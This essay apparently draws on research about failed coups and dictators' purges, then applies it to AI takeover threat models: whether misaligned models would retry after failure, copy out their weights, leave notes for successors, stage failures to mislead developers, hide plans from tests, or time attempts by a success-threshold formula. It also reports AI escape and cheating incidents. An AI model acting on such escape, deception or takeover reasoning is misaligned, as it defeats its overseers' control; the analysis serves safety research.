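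On average, a dictator's score rose by 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in a year when he survived one. The statistical model predicts a rise from 0.366 at the time of the failed coup to 0.497 two years later, after which the score levels off. If the eight forms of control in the score counted equally, each would be worth 0.125, so the predicted rise is roughly equivalent to a ruler gaining one more of them.

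*Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* also gives results for each item. The table shows them as percentage-point changes for the same ruler between the three years before a failed coup and the three years after. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Form of control | Powell and Thyne's failed coups | Failed coups in Colpus |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes officers for loyalty | +8* | +12* |
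| Purges officers without trial | +8* | +16* |
| Controls the security apparatus personally | +10 | +9 |
| Creates a loyal paramilitary force or guard | +4 | +7 |
| Controls appointments to high office | +12* | +10* |
| Creates a party to support him | +7 | +7 |
| Chooses the party's executive committee | 0 | −3 |
| Has no party executive, or one that approves whatever he decides | +6 | +2 |

The appendix describes loyalty-based promotion as the strongest result, but that item has three levels, while the others are yes-or-no questions. The table halves the estimates for loyalty-based promotion to make them comparable with the rest, and the result no longer stands out. The evidence for new guard forces is surprisingly weak, given how often they appear in accounts of individual dictators.

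Timoneda and colleagues expected rulers to concentrate on the security forces, because serving members took part in over 96% of coup attempts. Their estimates for the security items together are larger than those for the party items, and only the security estimates are statistically significant. But the margins of error are wide, so the difference could be due to chance. The security result holds when they leave out purges, so it doesn't just reflect rulers removing plotters.

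Among the dictators in this sample, personal control was falling slightly before the failed coup, from 0.385 three years earlier to 0.36 one year earlier, so on average these coups did not simply speed up an existing rise. Control grew afterwards both in regimes where it had been low and in those where it had been high. These results bear on the argument of Powell and colleagues, who think a failed coup pushes a ruler further in the direction he was already moving.

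This evidence is weak on timing because researchers score the index once a year, on 1 January, and so cannot separate what a ruler did just before a coup from what he did just after it. In Algeria, Houari Boumédiène dismissed or reassigned five members of the ruling council on 10 December 1967. Four days later Colonel Tahar Zbiri, whose faction he was pushing aside, sent tanks towards the capital and lost. Boumédiène's score rose from 0.427 to 0.59, but some of that rise may reflect the power grab that provoked the coup. A test in the appendix finds no clear sign that personal control was already higher in the one to three years before a failed coup, but a test based on yearly scores would miss a power grab made four days before one.

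### Whether control would have grown anyway

To estimate what a ruler would have done without the coup, which a before-and-after comparison does not show, Timoneda and colleagues used a method called synthetic control. It builds a stand-in for each case out of other cases. For one dictator, a computer might combine 50% of a second dictator's scores, 30% of a third's and 20% of a fourth's, choosing the weights that best match the first dictator's scores before his failed coup. If his scores then rise above the stand-in's, the coup may be the reason.

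They applied this method to 23 rulers who survived a coup and had no successful coup in the three years before or after it. The stand-ins came from 39 rulers who faced a successful coup but no failed one. Since luck partly decides whether a coup succeeds, both groups should have been at similar risk of facing one. The two groups' scores moved together before the failed coup. A year after it, the survivors' scores were 0.06 higher, which is close to the estimate from the simpler comparison.

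The choice of stand-ins may exaggerate this gap. A successful coup removes the ruler, so every stand-in eventually lost power, and some may have lost it because they never tightened their control. Matching rulers on their scores before the coup doesn't guarantee that they would have behaved alike afterwards.

In the appendix, Timoneda and colleagues also tested whether other violent threats strengthen a ruler as failed coups do. Personal control fell sharply after failed assassination attempts and then slowly recovered. After the start of a civil war, it dipped slightly and returned to its earlier level. These results suggest that dictators need more than an excuse to grab power. The researchers had expected no increase in either case. An assassin may have few accomplices inside the regime, so his failure exposes fewer rivals and gives other insiders less reason to fear for their positions.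 A civil war usually makes the ruler more dependent on his army.

These tests make the excuse theory less likely, but the argument doesn't explain why a failed assassination attempt would sharply reduce a dictator's control. Either something else was happening to those rulers or the estimate is unreliable.

The long-run results are weaker. When Timoneda and colleagues compared all the years after a failed coup with all the years before, and controlled for other factors, the difference was only about 0.04 to 0.06 and at best borderline significant. Perhaps the ruling circle recovers some of its influence. But dictators tend to gain control the longer they rule, so those who never faced a coup may catch up. In that case, the failed coup would have sped up a change that was coming anyway, and the ruler would not have lost any control.

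### Harsher purges and longer rule

A dictator can gather all power into his own hands and still fall the following year, so how long coup survivors last is a separate question. Easton and Siverson, who built a dataset of how severely leaders punished failed coups, found that harsher purges were associated with longer rule, but only for authoritarian leaders.

The difference makes sense if a purge protects a leader mainly against coups. A dictator who removes his rivals in the army has dealt with the people most likely to overthrow him, but an elected president who does the same still faces voters, term limits and his own party. Courts may also stop the president from removing anyone who wasn't involved in the coup attempt.

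But the link could arise simply because stronger rulers purge more. Suppose purges have no effect. Half of the rulers who survive a coup are strong, with a 5% chance of losing power each year, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. If strong rulers purge harshly 80% of the time and weak ones 20% of the time, all rulers who purge harshly will last 17 years on average and the others 8.

This is a realistic worry if, as Sudduth argues, rulers move against their armies mainly when the risk of a coup is low. A large purge can take months or years, which creates a similar problem. A ruler who falls six weeks after a failed coup has no time to finish one, and he may appear in the data as a lenient leader with a short tenure.

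The bias could also make harsh purges look less useful than they are, because a ruler who uncovers a large conspiracy has more people to punish and is probably in more danger. Researchers could reduce this bias by comparing rulers who faced coups of similar size and had similar control of their armies beforehand. Until somebody does, the link between purges and long rule is a reason to think that punishment often helps dictators stay in power, but it is a poor guide to how many years it adds to their rule.

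### Sierra Leone, Libya and Kenya

Siaka Stevens took office in Sierra Leone in 1968 thanks to a coup led by Colonel John Bangura. By 1971 Bangura commanded the army and had turned against him, partly because Stevens was purging officers who belonged to Bangura's ethnic group, the Temne. On 23 March soldiers attacked Stevens's residence. He went into hiding, and Bangura announced the takeover on the radio. Then the army's third-in-command denounced the coup in his own broadcast, and other senior officers arrested Bangura.

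Because the army had split, Stevens signed a defence pact with neighbouring Guinea three days after the attempt, and the first of 200 to 300 Guinean troops arrived two days later. He paid loyal soldiers to accept the foreigners and give up their own weapons. Within about a month, he had proposed a new paramilitary force and become executive president under a new constitution, with more power over appointments. He gave command of the army to Joseph Momoh, an officer from his own ethnic group who had passed him intelligence during the coup. The government executed Bangura that June. Stevens's score on the index rose from 0.251 to 0.585.

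The coups and counter-coups that had begun in 1967 stopped. Stevens's methods kept him safe until he retired in 1985 and handed the presidency to Momoh, but they didn't remove the risk of a coup for his successor. Junior officers overthrew Momoh in 1992.

Libya shows that a ruler can gain power after a failed coup without ending the attempts. Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969 with a council of twelve officers, and by 1974 he had given up the post of prime minister and his other administrative duties. In 1975, some council members and several army officers tried to overthrow him and failed. He cut the council to five members and abolished it in 1977. He also began to fill sensitive security posts with members of his own tribe. His index score rose by 62% after the failed coup.

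An air force unit at Tobruk rebelled in August 1980, and Gaddafi needed East German advisers to help crush the revolt. He responded with counterbalancing, which means creating rival armed forces so that no single one can carry out a coup. He armed revolutionary committees and set up several overlapping units, including a special brigade under one of his sons. In October 1993 another coup failed, involving members of the Warfalla, a tribe that had been his ally. After that he relied on a special guard force to protect him.

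Gaddafi's response to the 1975 coup attempt worked in that he kept power for 36 years, but it did not stop others from trying in 1980 and 1993. The 1975 plotters belonged to the council that ran the country, while the later ones were further from the centre of power, so their attempts may have been less likely to succeed. Gaddafi may have created some of these enemies himself, because each time he relied on a smaller group, he gave those outside it a reason to resent it.

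The attempt in Kenya on 1 August 1982 was much less threatening. According to Powell and colleagues, junior members of the air force seized the broadcaster, the airport, the central bank and the main post office, and announced that they had overthrown President Daniel arap Moi. They looted more than they fought, and loyal forces defeated them within the day.

Moi used the coup attempt to remove people far more important than the rebels. The government arrested and dismissed the heads of the air force, the police and the paramilitary police. Moi replaced them with loyal officers who were not Kikuyu, the ethnic group that had dominated the previous government. His allies then hinted that Charles Njonjo, a powerful minister who had once supported Moi, was a traitor. Njonjo lost his cabinet post, party membership and seat in parliament. Moi called an early election in September 1983, which removed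 many of Njonjo's supporters, and spent the next five years bringing the ruling party under the control of his office.

Powell and colleagues think Moi could not have tightened his control so quickly without the failed coup. But he had already made Kenya a one-party state that June, two months before the attempt, and that move partly provoked it. The failed coup probably made his next steps easier, but he might have tried to take them anyway.

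### When a survivor can use his advantage

In all three countries, the ruler's opponents revealed themselves, he had forces that would defend him, and he had time to act before anyone tried again. These conditions follow fairly directly from Timoneda and colleagues' argument, but the cases complicate each one.

The idea that a failed coup helps a ruler by exposing his enemies fits Sierra Leone and Libya, where the plotters included some of the most powerful men in the regime. It fits Kenya badly, because the rebels were too junior to matter, and Moi went after security chiefs suspected of ignoring warnings and a minister nobody had shown to be disloyal. He seems to have needed an excuse more than information. The assassination results suggest that an excuse alone is usually not enough, so Kenya is either an exception or evidence that a coup attempt is a better excuse than an assassination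 attempt.

The loyal forces can come from another country. Stevens relied on Guinean troops and Gaddafi on East German advisers, so a dictator with foreign allies willing to help may survive a coup that would have removed one without them. Loyal forces can also turn against the government they protected, as Niger's presidential guard did when it overthrew the elected government in July 2023 after saving it in March 2021.

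How quickly a ruler responds may matter most. Ghana's military rulers were overthrown 20 days after the mutiny of May 1979, and they spent part of that time putting Rawlings on trial. Stevens brought in the first foreign troops in five days. A ruler who waits for a full investigation may be overthrown before he can act on its findings.

Even a ruler who meets these conditions may gain nothing, as Zambia's President Kaunda found in 1990. Most of his army had stayed loyal, but he could not use that loyalty against a public that wanted him gone.

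Transitional governments, like dictators, can benefit from surviving a coup. In September 2015 Burkina Faso's presidential guard seized the leaders of a transitional government that was preparing elections. The army sided with protesters, and the president was back in office a week later. Powell and colleagues report that parliament could then quickly dissolve the guard regiment, which had been the main armed threat to the transition. The elections went ahead that November. The benefit was temporary, since two coups succeeded there in 2022.

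### What it costs to stay in power this way

An army that promotes officers for loyalty has less reason to promote them for skill. Libya largely dropped professional and technical standards for recruiting soldiers after 1975. Poorer and less heavily armed Chadian forces routed Libyan troops in 1987, and political recruitment may have contributed to the defeat. Stevens paid his soldiers to disarm, which protected him from them but did not help defend the country.

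The damage is not inevitable. War on the Rocks points out that Turkey's armed forces fought in Syria and Iraq after the failed coup of 2016, and credits President Erdoğan with choosing not to cripple them. That is generous, given how many generals and admirals his government dismissed. But Turkey's large army and substantial arms industry probably allowed it to absorb a purge that would have ruined a smaller force.

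Personal rule also leaves a dictator with fewer supporters. Algeria's ruling council had 26 members when Boumédiène took power, 14 by 1970 and eight by 1978. The remaining members depended on him and had few followers of their own, so they were unlikely to rebel but could also offer him little support in a crisis. Gaddafi had the same problem because he relied on his family and tribe, and by 1993 former allies were plotting against him.

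People who had nothing to do with the coup often suffer as well. After a failed attempt in Burundi in May 2015, President Pierre Nkurunziza's government first targeted senior officers it accused of taking part. Powell and colleagues describe how the crackdown spread to mass purges of Tutsi soldiers, executions and the destruction of the country's independent news organisations.

A dictator who removes every rival and institution that could restrain him may eventually suffer too, because those he removed might have negotiated his departure. Rebels killed Gaddafi in 2011 after a civil war. But Stevens retired, and Moi left office peacefully in 2002, so this kind of rule risks a violent end but does not usually lead to one.

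### The Wagner mutiny

On 23 and 24 June 2023, fighters from Wagner, a Russian mercenary company, marched towards Moscow under their leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, and then turned back. Within weeks, the historian Naman Habtom argued in War on the Rocks that President Vladimir Putin could become harder to remove than before, though many commentators said Putin had been humiliated and might soon fall.

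The mutiny may not have been a coup attempt. Prigozhin said he was protesting and did not want to overthrow the government, and he demanded the dismissal of the defence minister and the head of the general staff. If that was his aim, the mutiny did not target the president and would not count as a coup attempt. But Wagner had also promised that Russia would soon have a new president, and Habtom thinks any armed challenge to such a centralised system can be analysed as a coup. It is also debatable whether Wagner was part of the state, since it was a private company that depended on the government.

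Habtom's argument that surviving the mutiny could strengthen Putin rests partly on how few people joined it. Nobody in the president's inner military or intelligence circle visibly defected. Before the mutiny, the defence ministry had ordered mercenaries to sign contracts with it by 1 July, and afterwards the army began taking over Wagner's heavy weapons. Other semi-independent units were also coming under army control, which fits the pattern of a ruler who learns where the danger is and removes it.

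His historical examples are less persuasive. Besides Turkey, he discusses the murder of Julius Caesar, the 1934 Austrian putsch that killed the chancellor, and the 1991 Iraqi uprising, which was a popular revolt. These three may show that a regime can outlast an attack, but they provide little evidence about a leader who survives a challenge from his own side. The different results for assassinations, civil wars and coups are a good reason not to group them together.

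The commentators who saw weakness could also point out that an armed column had got far enough to frighten the government, and that the Kremlin at first promised not to prosecute the men who took part. Habtom replies that Russia has often made deals with rebels in other countries and used force against them later. Prigozhin died in a plane crash that August, which removed the most obvious person to try again. Putin was still in office a year after the mutiny, but he had already ruled Russia for more than two decades, and most people would have expected him to stay in office without it.

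## The argument from failed coups to failed AI takeovers, premise by premise

The coup record supports two opposite predictions about what would happen after an AI system tried and failed to take power. Most failed coups were followed by another attempt in the same country, which suggests that the danger would continue. But many rulers who survived a coup became harder to remove, which suggests that people would be safer afterward.

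The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. Further attempts often follow a failed bid for power.
2. The causes of this would also hold for AI.
3. A failed takeover attempt would leave someone able to try again.
4. Defenders would not improve faster than attackers.

If all four premises are true, one failed takeover attempt would not end the danger. The rival argument is that a failed attempt makes people safer, because it exposes the attacker and the defender then responds.

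A failed takeover attempt can reduce the danger and still leave it greater than people had thought. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a company's models would seize power if they could, and that such models would have a 30% chance of succeeding. They would then estimate the risk at 3%. The models try and fail, and the company's response cuts the chance that a second attempt succeeds to 10%. Since these models were misaligned all along, the actual risk has fallen from 30% to 10%. But people have only now learned that the models are misaligned, so their estimate rises from 3% to 10%.

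### Whether the causes of repeated coups carry over

At least 59% of failed coups between 1950 and 2015 were followed by another attempt in the same country, but nobody has shown that failing made the next attempt more likely. This lack of evidence matters less for AI, because the pessimistic argument requires only that attempts recur, whatever the reason. If the usual way of training models tends to produce misaligned ones, takeover attempts could recur as coups do in a country with weak institutions, even if no attempt influenced the next. In the earlier hypothetical, where each country's risk was constant, a coup raised a country's estimated risk from 2.8% to 7.4% without changing the risk itself. A first AI takeover attempt would similarly raise the estimated risk of another, even if it didn't make another more likely.

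A better objection to premise 1 is that lasting conditions can change. Costa Rica and Uruguay escaped the coup trap after rival groups agreed on elections they could accept, and developers might change how they train models after a failure. The 59% also can't be used as a probability for AI, because it describes countries where thousands of officers had up to 65 years to make the next attempt.

Premise 2 is harder to defend. Unpaid wages or a recession would not give a model a grievance. But later models could learn from earlier attempts, as officers do, through public reports in their training data or information that an earlier model left. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on the incidents of 2026, cites a letter in which US state attorneys general mentioned an OpenAI agent that had left instructions for future versions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* likewise describes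 models writing notes to help with future breakouts. A note matters only if a later model finds it and has a similar aim.

Punishment might work differently on a model. In the earlier formula, an officer who valued winning at 100, staying quiet at 40 and failing at −60 needed a 62.5% chance of success. But a model might care about some outcome in the world and not about its own survival. If failing were worth 30 to it, because its successors would probably pursue the same outcome anyway, and the other values stayed the same, it would need only a 14% chance. But if developers responded to a failure by training its successors differently, the model would lose what it cared about, and the threshold would rise again. The prospect of that retraining may therefore deter a model more than the threat of deletion.

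The best objection to premise 2 is that AIs might coordinate better than coup plotters do. In Singh's account, many coups fail because officers expect them to fail, so a failed coup is weak evidence that the plotters lacked strength. Copies of a single model might predict one another well enough to avoid this problem. If so, an AI's failure would more often mean that it was too weak, which favours the rival argument. But its successor would probably be more capable, so the reassurance might not last long.

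### What a failure would leave behind

A coup plotter is one person, and a government can jail him. But an AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run many copies of it. Whether there could be another attempt after a failed AI takeover depends on what happens to the weights and on what the developer trains next.

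| After the failure | Closest parallel among plotters | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The developer deletes every copy | Execution | It also removes copies that took no part |
| The developer keeps the weights in storage | Prison | The model can't escape unless somebody restarts it |
| The developer retrains the model and uses it again | A pardon and a return to uniform | Retraining may change the model's aims |
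| A copy runs on outside computers | Exile | One copy can become many |
| The developer trains a similar successor | A new faction from the same officer corps | The developer can change the training |

The best objection to premise 3 is that a developer can carry out a better purge than any ruler, because it can switch off every copy of a model at once without working out which ones would have joined a takeover attempt. A ruler has to guess who sympathised with the plotters and may punish many innocent people.

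But developers earn money from their models, so they may prefer to repair one that misbehaves. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticises developers for retraining a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. This resembles Spain's treatment of Antonio Tejero, who returned to uniform after seven months in prison for his first plot and later stormed parliament. Retraining could work better than prison did, since it might change what the model aims at, but a developer that doesn't understand why the model misbehaved would struggle to know whether its aims had changed.

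Withdrawal also fails if a copy has already left. Platformer warns that a model able to escape a test environment could eventually copy its weights out and set itself up elsewhere on the internet. The escaped copy would have lost its position inside the organisation, much as Colonel Cayard reached Guantánamo Bay without the means to attack Haiti again. It would need computers and a way to pay for them, and it would fall behind as developers trained better models, unless it could improve itself. But the Americans knew where Cayard was, whereas nobody could easily confirm that the last copy of an escaped model was gone. If a developer had published the weights for anyone to download, withdrawal would be hopeless from the start.

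In the discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, one contributor claims that catching a model clearly copying out its own weights would be an adequate warning, but admits that it might come too late and that some versions of the event would look too harmless to convince people. If developers catch the model before the copy is complete, they can still withdraw it, whereas if they catch it later they still get a warning, but a copy is already outside their control, like a coup leader who has fled into exile.

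If premise 3 is true, the most likely reason is that the failed model's successor resembles it. If the failed model's goals came from the training method, the successor would share them, much as a young officer from the same barracks would share the complaints of the officers before him. If the goals arose by chance, the successor might have different goals or be harmless. Two misaligned models with different goals could be rivals, but rivals sometimes join forces, as the factions that fought President Aquino in the Philippines did.

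Models could also pass on their goals deliberately if they trained their successors. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how people could use AI to seize power, describes a similar chain in which a chief executive orders his AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation then does the same to the next. A misaligned model might start such a chain without being ordered to.

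Suppose there is a 5% chance that a copy has escaped and a separate 40% chance that the next model shares the failed model's goals. The chance that at least one of them could try again is

1 − (0.95 × 0.60) = 43%.

Perfect security against copying would lower this only to 40%, while halving the chance of a like-minded successor would lower it to 24%. These numbers are invented, and security would matter more if escape were much more likely. But they illustrate why a developer may achieve little by deleting a dangerous model and then training another in the same way.

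### Whether defenders would keep up

Rulers who survive coups improve their defences. Timoneda and colleagues found that dictators' personal control rose for about two years after a failed coup and then levelled off. That one improvement was often enough, because a colonel commanded much the same kind of force in 1985 as in 1975. Successive AI models become more capable, so a single improvement in defences might not be enough for long.

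A simple model gives a sense of how long it would last. Let *a* be the attacker's strength and *d* the defender's, and let an attempt succeed with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*). At first *a* is 1 and *d* is 3, so the chance is 25%. After a failed attempt the defender doubles its strength to 6, and the chance falls to 14%. Each new generation of models then makes the attacker 50% stronger and the defender 20% stronger. The attacker makes up the lost ground after

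ln 2 / ln(1.5/1.2) ≈ 3.1

generations, and the chance is back to 25%. If both sides grew at the same rate, it would stay at 14% permanently. Premise 4 is therefore mainly a claim about growth rates, and coups provide almost no evidence about those.

The best objection to premise 4 is that defenders can use the new models too. Forethought recommends using powerful hacking abilities to strengthen the defences of AI developers, governments and essential infrastructure before those abilities are widely deployed. This could bring the two growth rates closer together. But it would work badly if the models on guard were misaligned. Niger's president faced a similar problem when he was overthrown by the same guard that had protected his inauguration from a coup attempt two years earlier.

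The best support for premise 4 is that no single actor defends against AI takeovers. A ruler who has survived a coup wants to live, commands at least part of the army and can act the same day. AI developers and states, by contrast, compete with each other, and a developer that stops to improve its security may fall behind one that doesn't.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of permanently losing control of a model. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 9.6%. One developer then survives a takeover attempt and cuts its own risk to 0.5%. If the others learn nothing, the combined chance falls only to 8.2%. If all five make the same improvement, it falls to 2.5%. Most of the possible reduction in risk therefore depends on the four developers that did not experience the attempt.

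Those developers may not even know what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for OpenAI to explain it more fully. The following week, OpenAI's chief executive was in Washington to push for a quick rollout of the model involved, according to *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026). AI developers have to worry that a competitor will overtake them while they improve their security, which is rarely a concern for a ruler after a failed coup.

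### Whether people act on warning shots

The rival argument works only if people respond to what a failure reveals. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an essay from late 2023, quotes a comment by Stefan Schubert, who expects a much stronger reaction to serious harm from AI than to an oil spill or a crypto scam. He argues that people understand oil spills and don't usually fear that one will lead to many more, whereas AI is new, poorly understood and getting more powerful every year.

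The essay supports this with President Biden's executive order on AI, the British government's AI safety summit and a public statement by leading AI scientists about the risk of extinction. These show that governments and scientists can take a danger seriously before a disaster. They are weaker evidence that the response will last, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view on their website, If Anyone Builds It. They list cases in which models cheated on coding problems, pretended to share their developers' goals or tried to overwrite a successor's weights. They write that people used to say such behaviour would make the world take notice, but the actual response was "a collective shrug".

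*The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, offers an explanation. The effect is named after a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others correctly dismiss it. By the time the technology improves and the same concern becomes reasonable, people have learned to ignore it.

This is plausible for small steps, but the fact that people ignored early alarms is weak evidence about how they would react to a takeover attempt. If those alarms were overblown, as stated on the website, ignoring them was not a mistake. Rulers ignore many rumours of plots and still respond when tanks appear in the street. The page on warning shots dates from August 2025, and the incidents of 2026 drew a much stronger reaction.

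The website's point about confused lessons is more convincing. Its example is a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, after which AI companies argue that they must move faster to build better defences. Something similar happened on a small scale in July 2026, when Axios treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a warning to those who defend utilities, banks and hospitals against hackers, while Platformer treated it as a reason to regulate AI. Another essay, *What happened*, reserves the term "clean warning shot" for an event in which AI is unambiguously at the centre. The Hugging Face attack probably qualified, and people still disagreed about what it was a warning of.

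The attack was not clearly a takeover attempt either. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to a test. The attack is therefore better evidence about how people respond to warnings than about what an AI would do after failing to take power.

Even people who agree on the danger need to know what went wrong. If Anyone Builds It contrasts AI with the Apollo programme, where a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause and redesign the craft. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers can't yet trace a model's behaviour in this way. If a takeover attempt failed because of an accident, such as a server crash, a developer that credited its own safeguards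 would think it was safer than it was.

Preparation may matter more than the size of the shock. According to the website, risky research on making viruses more dangerous largely continued after COVID-19, although a laboratory leak remained a possible cause of the pandemic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks as an opportunity to do so, even though Iraq had little to do with them. In Sierra Leone, President Stevens could bring in foreign troops quickly because he had an ally willing to send them. These cases suggest that a failed AI takeover attempt would mostly advance plans that people had already made, whether or not those plans addressed the danger.

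### Failures staged to mislead

Rulers sometimes stage a coup attempt to gain an excuse for a purge. With AI, the attacker might have a reason to stage a failed attempt. For example, a model could make attempts that stop whenever its developer adds a certain instruction. The developer might conclude the instruction works and rely on it with a more powerful model. Or a system that had already copied itself elsewhere could stage a failure to frighten people into pausing rival AI projects, which would give it more time.

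In either case, the defender would act on the failure and end up less safe, so the rival argument would be wrong even if people responded quickly. Unlike most things scientists study, a capable model might understand what the test is for and anticipate the conclusion its developer would draw.

But staging a failure is risky, because it reveals that the model is misaligned and the developer might respond by withdrawing every copy. The model would have to predict that people would be frightened enough to do what it wanted, but not so frightened that they did more. If the response to warnings is as erratic as Yudkowsky and Soares think, that prediction would be very hard to make. A model that could make it reliably might have better ways to gain power.

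People could also stage or exaggerate an incident. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* covers a dispute over whether OpenAI's account of its escaped model was advertising. One warning sign of a staged coup is that the ruler is the only source of evidence for it. That sign is absent here, because Hugging Face confirmed the breach. It would also be absent if the model had failed deliberately, since the attack would be real and only its apparent purpose would be false.

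### Attempts that never fail in public

Both arguments assume that people would see a takeover attempt fail. But a capable AI might never make a failed attempt, because if it could judge its prospects well, it would wait until it was almost certain to win. *If Anyone Builds It* therefore says that superintelligences don't give warning shots, and that any disaster that serves as a warning will almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

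Researchers can't count the officers who considered a coup and held back, and the equivalent problem with AI is worse. Suppose there are 100 misaligned AI systems. Twenty act immediately, each with a 1% chance of success, while the other 80 wait until they have a 90% chance. If the attempts are independent, there is an 82% chance that all twenty fail. Developers would then have stopped every attempt, but they would not have learned how they would fare against the other 80. If they removed only the systems that had misbehaved, those 80 would remain.

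The satirical story *Nicholas Decker in Hell* mocks this kind of false confidence. Demons plan to give ten million human captives super-strength, although the humans would outnumber them a thousand to one. One demon isn't worried about a revolt, because the demons have beaten humans extra hard after every attempt to escape. After those beatings, the captives may have accepted their situation, or they may only have learned to wait.

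The selection objection weakens both arguments. Without visible failures, the pessimist would have no repeat attempts to predict, and the optimist would have no lessons to apply. The danger could still continue, but the record of failed coups would no longer be a reason to expect it.

However, this selection may be less complete. Coup plotters also choose when to act, and about half still fail. An AI could be excellent at hacking but poor at predicting how a company or government will react, so it might overestimate its chances. It might also have reasons to act early despite poor odds, which the next section examines.

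Developers may also find evidence before any attempt. About a quarter of the events in the Cline Center's data are conspiracies that never became attempts. A developer can read a model's written reasoning and test the same model in many simulated crises, which a ruler can't do with his generals. This advantage would shrink if models learned to recognise tests and conceal their plans.

### People who use AI to seize power

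In Forethought's main scenarios, a person uses AI to seize power. The report assumes AI that is better than the best human experts in fields such as hacking, weapons design and strategy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only them. An executive at an AI company could build systems that appear to serve an army but are secretly loyal to the executive. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to break into military networks or secretly build weapons.

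Evidence from coups applies better to these cases, where the plotter is human, than to a misaligned AI. He can fear prison or hope for a pardon, and no copy of him exists elsewhere. The formula for when an officer should risk a coup applies to him with little change, as do the findings about purges and amnesties.

According to the report, the greatest danger comes from military officials, heads of state and leaders of AI projects, but the coup statistics still describe only the first group well. A general who used AI to remove a president would be making a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition. A president who used it to dissolve the legislature would be carrying out a self-coup, which their data exclude. The data also exclude the head of a private AI company, who doesn't belong to the state.

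AI would also reduce the number of people a plotter needs. Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely have coup attempts because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. Robots that obeyed one person would remove this protection, even if the army were only partly automated. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

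Fewer helpers would make a plot easier to keep secret. If each helper has an independent 5% chance of revealing the plan, a plot with 20 helpers has a 36% chance of staying secret, and a plot with three has an 86% chance.

A coup would also depend less on what soldiers expected. Officers who wait to see which side is winning can decide the outcome, but a machine that obeys one person doesn't wait. Coups would become more like contests of strength, so a failure would be better evidence that the plotter was too weak. Expectations would still matter wherever human officers remained. In one of the report's scenarios, plotters hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses and use it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

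After a failed coup that relied on AI, the ruler would have fewer people to punish and less reason to purge thousands of innocent officials. There might be no faction left to try again. But the AI system that made the attempt possible would still exist, and the next person with access to it would have the same opportunity. Arresting the plotter would therefore do little to prevent another attempt unless the government also changed who could control the system.

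A successful coup would be more dangerous with AI than it is today. Many coup leaders now lose power within a year, probably in part because they depend on armed men who can turn against them. Forethought warns that a ruler with loyal AI systems could replace even his closest allies and might stay in power indefinitely. That would end the coup trap after a single success. But the ruler could be wrong about the systems' loyalty. Forethought's report also considers plotters who unknowingly rely on misaligned AI, which could take power from them after their coup succeeds.

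Several of the report's recommendations resemble counterbalancing. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup, and that auditors check models for secret loyalties. It also advises against combining AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

This advice shows how reducing one of the two dangers could increase the other. A single project could respond to a misaligned AI much as a ruler responds to a coup, without worrying that a competitor would overtake it. Forethought accepts that centralisation could reduce racing between developers and improve security. But centralisation would also give the project's leaders an unusually good opportunity to seize power themselves.

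## Whether an AI would wait, try early or try again

Some officers attempt a coup despite poor odds because they expect to lose their posts anyway, as many of Turkey's plotters reportedly did in 2016. A misaligned AI might always be in that position. Developers keep retraining their models and replacing them with better ones, so a model whose goals differ from its developer's has reason to think its opportunity won't last.

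In the plotter's formula, an attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above (*Q* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*), where *W* is the value of winning, *Q* of staying quiet and *F* of failing. If an AI expects its developer to replace it or change its goals whether or not it acts, staying quiet is worth no more than failing, so *Q* − *F* is zero and any chance of success is enough. An indiscriminate purge also lowers the chance of success that officers need, but a ruler can choose not to carry one out, while a developer can hardly stop improving its models.

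The threshold would rarely be exactly zero, because the AI might have something to lose besides itself. Suppose winning is worth 100 to it, and staying quiet is worth 10 because there is a 10% chance that a later model will share its goals and win. If a failed attempt would lead the developer to change its training methods and cut that chance to 2%, the threshold is 8/98, or about 8%. An AI that cared only about its own future would lack this reason to wait. There would be no reason to hurry, though, if the AI didn't mind having its goals changed, and some people expect most AIs to be like that.

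### When seizing power would make sense

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller account of the choice in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He starts with conditions that human plotters usually meet and an AI might not. The AI must be able to make plans, its behaviour must follow from them, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also consider taking power as an option.

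It must also care about some outcome in the world that is far enough ahead to leave time to take power and use it. An AI that cares only about finishing a task in the next ten minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes a year. Carlsmith thinks this requirement is a weak point in the usual argument for expecting AIs to seek power. Companies want AIs that can work on long projects, but an AI can care about next year's profits without caring about the distant future.

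If an AI meets all these conditions, its choice depends on five factors, which fit the plotter's formula closely:

| Carlsmith's factor | What it measures | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How good the AI's best peaceful option is | Raises *Q* |
| Ambition | How much it values the power it would end up with | Raises *W* |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there | Lowers *W* |
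| Failure aversion | How much it dislikes trying and failing | Lowers *F* |
| Chance of success | How likely it thinks it is to win | Compared with the threshold |

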